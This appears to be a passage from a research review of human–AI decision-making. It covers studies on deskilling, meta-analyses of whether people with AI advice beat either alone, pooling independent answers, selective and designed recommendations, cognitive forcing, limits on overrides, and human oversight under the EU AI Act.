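Researchers who want only the global effect can assign each person to always or never have advice. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have advice and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing people who have just received advice with those who have never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing people who have just lost it with those who have never had it gives the skilling effect.

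The design needs many participants because each comparison uses only some of them. In simulations where deference grew over time, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than a design that switches from case to case, even when the habit was as strong as in the example. When the habit was a quarter as strong, it needed about 3,700. If colleagues influence one another, researchers may have to assign whole clinics or offices, rather than individuals, to each schedule.

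### Skill without the machine

The skilling effect is relevant to the fear that people who use AI will lose the ability to work without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, brought this fear to wide attention. It found that, in colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors detected precancerous growths less often after their centres introduced AI than before.

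The study was observational, so the fall may have had other causes. Suppose doctors find growths in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. If the share of older patients drops from half to 30%, the detection rate falls from 30% to 26% without any loss of skill. A heavier workload could also leave doctors less time for each examination. A comparison group of similar doctors who had never used AI would help rule out changes that affected all doctors.

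Even if the fall is real, doctors may have become worse at recognising growths, or they may have got used to a program that points them out and begun to search less carefully. The less careful searching might disappear after a few weeks without AI, so researchers would have to keep following doctors after taking the AI away to tell the two explanations apart. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on loss of skill as still at an early stage.

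*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that a very reliable assistant could keep people from acquiring skill. According to the theory, people learn to judge for themselves by checking answers, and they check less when an assistant has always been right. Such an assistant may therefore teach them less than one known to make mistakes, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. The paper supports this with a model and a simulation, and proposes an experiment to test it.

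The theory implies that the assistant's errors are useful only because they prompt people to check. A genuine check should teach them as much whatever prompts it, so a trainee with a faultless assistant could learn just as well if a supervisor made them work through the cases themselves.

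## Does a person with machine advice beat the better of the two alone?

Many experiments never test the machine alone, so they cannot be used to answer this question. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. They found 74 papers with 106 experiments, which gave 370 results because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

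The researchers compared people who had AI with people alone, and then with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. They counted a result as complementarity only if people with AI did better in the second comparison. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of five percentage points.

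| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The comparison with the better of the two showed no such pattern.

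### When the machine is the stronger party

People working with AI did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help, which was more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

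People's tendency to keep their own answer probably also affects whether the pair beats the better of the two alone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of yes-or-no decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

Suppose people did the same in Cabrera and colleagues' two tasks, and that their errors were unrelated to the AI's.

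| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Cases where only the AI is right | 33% | 14% |
| Cases where only the person is right | 15% | 22% |
| Person with AI | 63% | 81% |
| Compared with the better party | 10 points worse | About equal |

The same reluctance to switch lowers accuracy by ten points when the machine is better than the person, but has almost no effect when the person is better. It cannot explain why the real participants reached 90% accuracy on the bird task. They must also have been good at telling right advice from wrong, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

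### Creating, explaining and showing confidence

The combination did worse than the better party alone in decision tasks (g = −0.27) and slightly better in creation tasks, such as writing text (g = 0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, although only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, people can supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine parts.

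However, the advantage of creation tasks may largely reflect whether people or the AI did better alone. In those tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations and people alone by 0.52, which implies that people were ahead of the AI by roughly half a standard deviation. In decision tasks, the AI was ahead by a similar amount. Language models write far better now than the systems in those experiments did, so the advantage may not last.

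Explanations made little difference (g = −0.25 with them and −0.21 without). Results were somewhat better when people saw how confident the AI was (g = −0.12, compared with −0.29 when they did not), but neither difference was statistically significant.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The average is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular workplace, because results vary widely. The researchers estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average loss. If they follow a bell curve, the combination beats the better party in about 42% of cases. In the raw counts, the combination did better in 140 of 315 accuracy results from decision tasks, or 44%.

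The 370 results are not all independent, since several often come from the same participants or research team. The main analysis allowed for results from the same experiment being related. Grouping results by paper instead gave nearly the same average (−0.22), and leaving out any single paper, experiment or result kept the average between −0.28 and −0.19.

The experiments may also differ from real work. Crowd workers produced 164 of the 370 results, and theirs were somewhat worse than other participants' (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. A more serious limit is that in over 95% of the combinations the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision, so the study provides little evidence about other ways of combining people and machines.

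Participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. When people received explanations but not this feedback, the person and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), perhaps because feedback let people check whether the explanations were a sign of good advice.

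Giving people feedback is promising, but the positive estimate comes from 24 results, and its interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

A referee raised a different problem in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Organisations often keep people involved to prevent rare but disastrous errors, which have little effect on average performance. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 18 that each cause one unit of harm and two that each cause 100. A reviewer who catches one of the two disastrous errors but adds ten ordinary ones lowers accuracy from 98% to 97.1%, yet reduces total harm from 218 units to 128. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and called for measures that account for how harmful different errors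 are. But people do not necessarily catch the disastrous errors, and an experiment with a few dozen cases per person cannot easily show whether they do.

Comparing with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because the researchers identified the better one separately in each experiment, after seeing the results. An organisation that has never tested its staff and its software on the same cases does not know which is better. If it had to choose one policy for all the situations in these experiments, giving people AI would have beaten relying on people alone, and probably relying on AI alone (the 0.30 in the first table). The advantage over AI alone comes entirely from cases where the AI was weaker than the people. An organisation that runs a trial and finds that its machine is better should therefore compare the combination with the machine alone.

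### Experiments with language models

In the 2024 analysis, the average result for people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. Their advantage over AI alone grew, while their gain over people alone changed much less. This suggests that the later experiments used AI that was weaker relative to the participants, not that people had become better at using it.

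A newer analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies and extract their numbers. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | Mostly older AI (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
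| Compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The second comparison does not show that the problem has become worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20. Fewer than one in ten results included a test of the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its models are probably older than those in use now.

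Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), but the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system re-examined another 30 and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Medical studies have found similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though it describes the evidence as preliminary. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' review of 52 studies of AI in health care found complementarity less often than expected.

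In two trials, clinicians gained different amounts from using AI, but the AI alone scored highest in both. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 76% with a chatbot and 74% without it. The chatbot alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and those who used the AI scored 7 to 10 points higher. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

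### Pooling answers that nobody has seen

People and machines can also answer separately, and a formula can then combine their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development with 2,133 written medical cases. They had 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians on an online platform, and asked five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

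The formula gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a source's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight based on the source's past accuracy, then adds them up across sources. Suppose a patient with swollen lymph nodes in the chest has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and all sources have equal weight.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
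| Physician A | Tuberculosis | Sarcoidosis |
| Physician B | Lymphoma | Sarcoidosis |
| Language model | Histoplasmosis | Sarcoidosis |

Sarcoidosis gets 1.5 points and each other diagnosis gets 1, so the pooled answer is right even though nobody ranked it first. The errors cancel because they are spread over many diagnoses, while everyone who considered the right one adds to its score.

In one study of medical diagnosis, combining one physician's diagnoses with one model's gave better results than using either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual physician had listed it. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Adding a physician can therefore help more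 than the physician's own accuracy would suggest.

Zöller and colleagues simulated the pooling with recorded answers rather than testing it on patients. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so the researchers regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Physicians would probably have less to add to newer models.

### Why independence matters

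Seeing the machine's answer first can make a group less accurate even if it makes each member more accurate. Suppose two people and a machine decide yes-or-no cases by majority vote. Each person alone is right in 75% of cases and the machine in 80%, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Each person's accuracy | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the machine's answer | 75% | 86% |
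| Both see it and switch to it in half of disagreements | 77.5% | 82% |

In the second row, a wrong answer from the machine also wins over some of the people who would have outvoted it.

People's errors are usually related, even when they work separately. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes in simulated committees raised this to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if the errors had been unrelated. Advice does not always make people's errors more alike, however. People who had AI help during the task made more varied errors, and voting improved their accuracy more. The AI may have corrected common mistakes and left those particular to each person.

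Berger, Analytis and colleagues directly compared advice with pooling. In their pooling procedure, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer breaks any tie. In simulations using recorded decisions, this procedure beat giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Person with advice ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
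|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

The tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, so they side with the AI far more often when the AI is right. Tie-breakers do worse when the AI is wrong, partly because cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. On these figures, they settle about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people with advice. But always siding with the AI would also settle 21 correctly. On average, then, the procedure recovers what people lose by rejecting good advice, but does little better than the AI alone.

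The procedure also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The people who received advice had no second person to help them, so part of the advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the answers separate. Pooling also needs people who can do the task. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The procedure did worse there than three of the seven versions of advice with explanations, because the tie-breaker was barely better than chance.

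## Which designs lead to better combined decisions?

When separate answers are pooled, no one person makes the final decision. Organisations that want one person to make it can change whether that person sees the machine's advice, how the advice is presented, what the person must do before deciding, or how far the person may depart from the advice. These changes can achieve little if the joint decisions already use all the useful information available to the person and the machine, so it helps to measure first how much of that information goes unused.

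### Measuring unused information

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a measure that needs only past decisions and their outcomes. As in their work on reliance, the benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds of each outcome. R(D) is the average payoff this decision-maker could achieve by seeing only the decisions D that people made. R(D, V) is the payoff from also seeing some further information V. The difference is the value of V that the decisions have left unused:

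unused value of V = R(D, V) − R(D)

The idea is that if people have used a piece of information, it will have affected their decisions.

Suppose a loan officer approves 50 applications and 10 of the borrowers default. Ten of the 50 borrowers had no guarantor, and seven of the ten without a guarantor defaulted. An ideal decision-maker who knew the officer's decisions and which borrowers had guarantors would refuse those ten, correcting seven mistakes but reversing three right decisions. The unused value is the net gain of four right decisions. If only four of the ten had defaulted, the unused value would be zero, because borrowers without a guarantor would still default more often than the rest, but not often enough to change any decision.

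V can also be the AI's predictions, which shows how much the AI could add to people's decisions, or people to the AI's. This measure is more useful than the AI's accuracy alone, because a new model may have improved only on cases that people already get right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* likewise argues that what matters for assistance is the joint value of what the person and the AI know.

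Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. People's own judgements captured about 15% of the value of all the available information, and their judgements with the AI's help captured about 30%. Ideal use of the AI's predictions would have captured about 65%, more than twice the value of the assisted judgements. In a second example, which used chest X-rays with blood tests as the answer key, radiologists' reports and AI predictions each contained information that the other lacked.

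The measure requires known outcomes, so selective labels are a problem. With few records, it can also mistake chance patterns for information.

### Advising only some of the time

Advice can make a person's estimate worse when it was already closer to the truth than the algorithm's. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, looked at data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's worse.

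Noti and Chen trained a second algorithm to show the risk algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. They tested this on 1,096 online participants, who each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to miss court or commit a crime before trial. In the table, the score is 1 minus the average squared error. A false alarm is an estimate above 30% for a defendant who did neither.

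| When participants saw the advice | Score | False alarms among non-violators | Missed violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the trained system expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The last row shows an upper limit, because no real system can know the outcome in advance. The trained system chose correctly whether to advise in 74% of cases, and its users did better than people who always saw the advice. The risk algorithm alone still scored higher, at 0.80. Participants beat it on a second measure, based on the plain average error, but people can improve their score on that measure by exaggerating. Someone who thinks a defendant's risk is 30% gets the best expected result by answering 0%.

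People also followed advice more often when it was rare. They gave exactly the advised answer 31% of the time when they always saw advice, 68% when it appeared in random cases and 74% when the trained system chose the cases. Better timing can't explain the 68%, because those cases were chosen at random, and within the random group, people who happened to get less advice followed it more. People who always saw advice also began to imitate the algorithm, which never answered 0%. They almost never gave that answer, although people without advice gave it in about a tenth of cases and were unusually accurate when they did.

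People missed more violators with the trained system than with constant advice. Among 1,000 defendants of whom 326 are violators, as in the experiment, the trained system would lead to about 102 fewer false alarms but 31 more missed violators. A court that considers a missed violator more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice, unless it also changed the 30% cut-off. Selective advice also takes more work, because the person has to make an estimate in every case before the system can determine whether to give advice.

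### Recommendations built around people's responses

Alibaba changed its packing instructions to account for how packers would respond to them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give a general theory of such designs. They classify cases by what the person would decide without a recommendation and whether the person would comply with one. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice. A recommendation therefore changes a decision only when the person complies and would otherwise have chosen differently. A designer should make the recommendation right for those cases, even if that makes it less accurate in others.

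In a test of the theory, 1,083 online participants decided which of 25 invented applicants to hire. Participants saw the job each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm received only a personality type from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

Five applicants had personality type E, and three of them were good, so an algorithm that predicts only quality recommends hiring type E. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants had reason to hire whatever the algorithm recommended. The table assumes that participants hired the engineers and followed the recommendation for everyone else.

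| Type E applicants | Decision after "hire" | Decision after "don't hire" |
|---|---|---|
| Two good engineers | Hire (right) | Hire (right) |
| One good communications applicant | Hire (right) | Reject (wrong) |
| Two bad applicants | Hire (wrong) | Reject (right) |
| Right decisions | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

"Don't hire" is the less accurate prediction for the group but the better recommendation. Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the most accurate predictions, and 81.6% with recommendations designed for the applicants who were not engineers. Someone who followed those recommendations blindly would have been right only 72% of the time. The best algorithm working alone would have been right 76% of the time, so participants using the recommendations did better than either people or algorithms alone, a result called complementarity.

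Two other versions gave no recommendation for some personality types, and participants scored 78.8% and 80.1% with them. An ideal user of the second version would have made one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants made more, partly because their own decisions were erratic when they had no recommendation, so withholding recommendations is useful only if people decide well without them.

This design fails if people don't override when the designer expects them to. A tired manager who began to accept every recommendation would do worse with it than with the plain predictions. People also have to understand the algorithm they are using. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked. Among those 376, the differences between designs were mostly not significant.

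McLaughlin and Spiess knew the true quality of every applicant and gave participants the full list. For real organisations, they propose a rule based on the mistakes people make without advice. Among applicants who look alike to the algorithm, the rule recommends hiring if most of those whom managers rejected would have been good, and rejection if most of those hired turned out badly. Otherwise it makes no recommendation. The rule improves decisions if people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if the system does not make their remaining decisions worse. But few employers know how good the applicants they rejected would have been.

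### Showing reasons and confidence

Explanations have made little difference in most experiments. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A list of the model's inputs, which helped people in the demand experiments, can meet this condition.

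Guo and colleagues designed a more elaborate explanation. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. They used two equally accurate AIs. One could add more to what participants knew, because it used two features whose names the researchers had hidden from them, while the other used only features they understood. Some participants also saw how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the AI's estimate. For others, the display highlighted the features that contributed most beyond what people already knew.

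With the AI that had more to add, participants' average error fell by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation, 5.9 with the standard one and 6.9 with the highlights. With the other AI, it fell by only 5.3 points with the highlights, compared with an average of roughly 6.3 for the other two displays. So the highlights seem to have helped only with the AI that had more to add. Without them, participants gained no more from that AI than from the other.

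Another approach is to show how confident the AI is, but people may not react to a stated probability as a statistician would. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) therefore tried showing false confidence figures in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged the period of paintings, the location of city photographs, whether comments were sarcastic and how much people earned. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. People changed their answers after seeing this advice in only about half of cases.

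The researchers modelled these reactions and used the model to choose α and β in the formula

shown log-odds = α · original log-odds + β

where the log-odds are those of the answer the AI favours. With α and β both equal to 1, for example, a confidence of 50% appears as 73%, 60% as 80% and 90% as 96%. The recommended answer stays the same, but the AI seems surer of it.

In a test with British participants, exaggerating the advice's confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain was also statistically significant when the researchers combined British and American results (p = 0.009). Exaggeration probably worked because the advice was more accurate than unaided participants (78% to 90% correct, compared with 64% to 73%), which is also why persuasive explanations can help.

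Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Of 100 answers that deserve 60% confidence, about 40 are wrong, and with the values above, people would see all 100 at 80%. The participants never learned which answers were right, but regular users might discover that the figures were inflated and start to ignore them. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead people and do not consider it suitable for practical use.

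### Making people think first

"Cognitive forcing" means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs. One required people to answer before they saw the advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. The advice came from a simulated AI, which misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

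When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who immediately saw its advice and explanation chose the same wrong ingredient, compared with 48% of those with a forcing design. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient. The middle column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
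| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them reject more wrong advice, but apparently also more correct advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases. This estimate is rough because the gap in the middle column is small, but it suggests that forcing suits weak systems, or decisions where accepting a wrong recommendation is especially harmful. When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think still did worse than people who had no AI.

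The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a short delay may work as well as requiring people to answer first. For the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who said they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction could therefore reject the design that helps users catch the most errors.

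Researchers are now testing forcing designs with language models, where it is harder to tell whether someone has relied on the AI too much. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* proposes measuring how similar a person's text is to the AI's, and an interface that prompts writers to reflect. Similarity doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, since a writer may keep a sentence because it is good. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares forcing designs in AI-assisted writing by their effects on trust, over-reliance and how critically people feel they are thinking. Researchers need to check that feeling against the quality of the work, because people's preferences matched their performance poorly in the meal experiment.

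### Dividing the cases and limiting overrides

An organisation can also let the machine decide the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to people, as in the calculations for chest X-rays. But the choice should also depend on how often people get such cases right. For example, the machine should decide cases in which its confidence is 70% if people get only 60% of them right, while people should decide cases in which its confidence is 90% if they get 95% of them right.

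In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, the best way to divide the cases between people and the algorithm, based on how people performed without advice, would have been to give people personality type A and the algorithm the other four types. About 78% of decisions would have been right, compared with 81.6% when people received the best recommendations and could override them. Dividing the cases saves people work, but it makes no use of what they know about the cases the algorithm decides.

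One compromise is to let people change the machine's answer only within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast students' percentile ranks in a mathematics test. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

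A second study with 816 people varied the limit.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People cared whether they could adjust the model's forecasts, but hardly cared by how much. In both studies, those who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate and earned more, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again after learning how they had done.

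These participants had no private information, since the model used the same facts about each student as they did. A tight limit therefore looks better here than it would in many jobs. A shop manager who knows that a street will be closed next week needs to cut the forecast by far more than 2%. A limit on the number of overrides, such as the 10 in 20 that Dietvorst and colleagues tried, suits such knowledge better because it allows a few large corrections. In the first study, almost as many people chose the model under this limit as under a limit on size.

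Participants who always saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely also outperformed those who had to accept or reject the model as a whole. They moved the forecasts by 8 percentiles on average, and none had an average error above 28 percentiles. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not making people choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

### Human oversight in EU law

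Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that providers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The paper notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. An overseer who heeds the warning may start to reject good advice, and the Act has no matching warning about under-reliance.

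According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other researchers at the European Commission (2024) tested whether human oversight of AI recommendations prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real people and chose whom to hire or lend to from each pair. Participants earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more money. Some decided alone, while others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser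 extent, Germans.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

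The result is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness, since these overseers knew about the specific fault. But the experiment did not test whether they could catch ordinary mistakes. The generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one in the researchers' checks, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.
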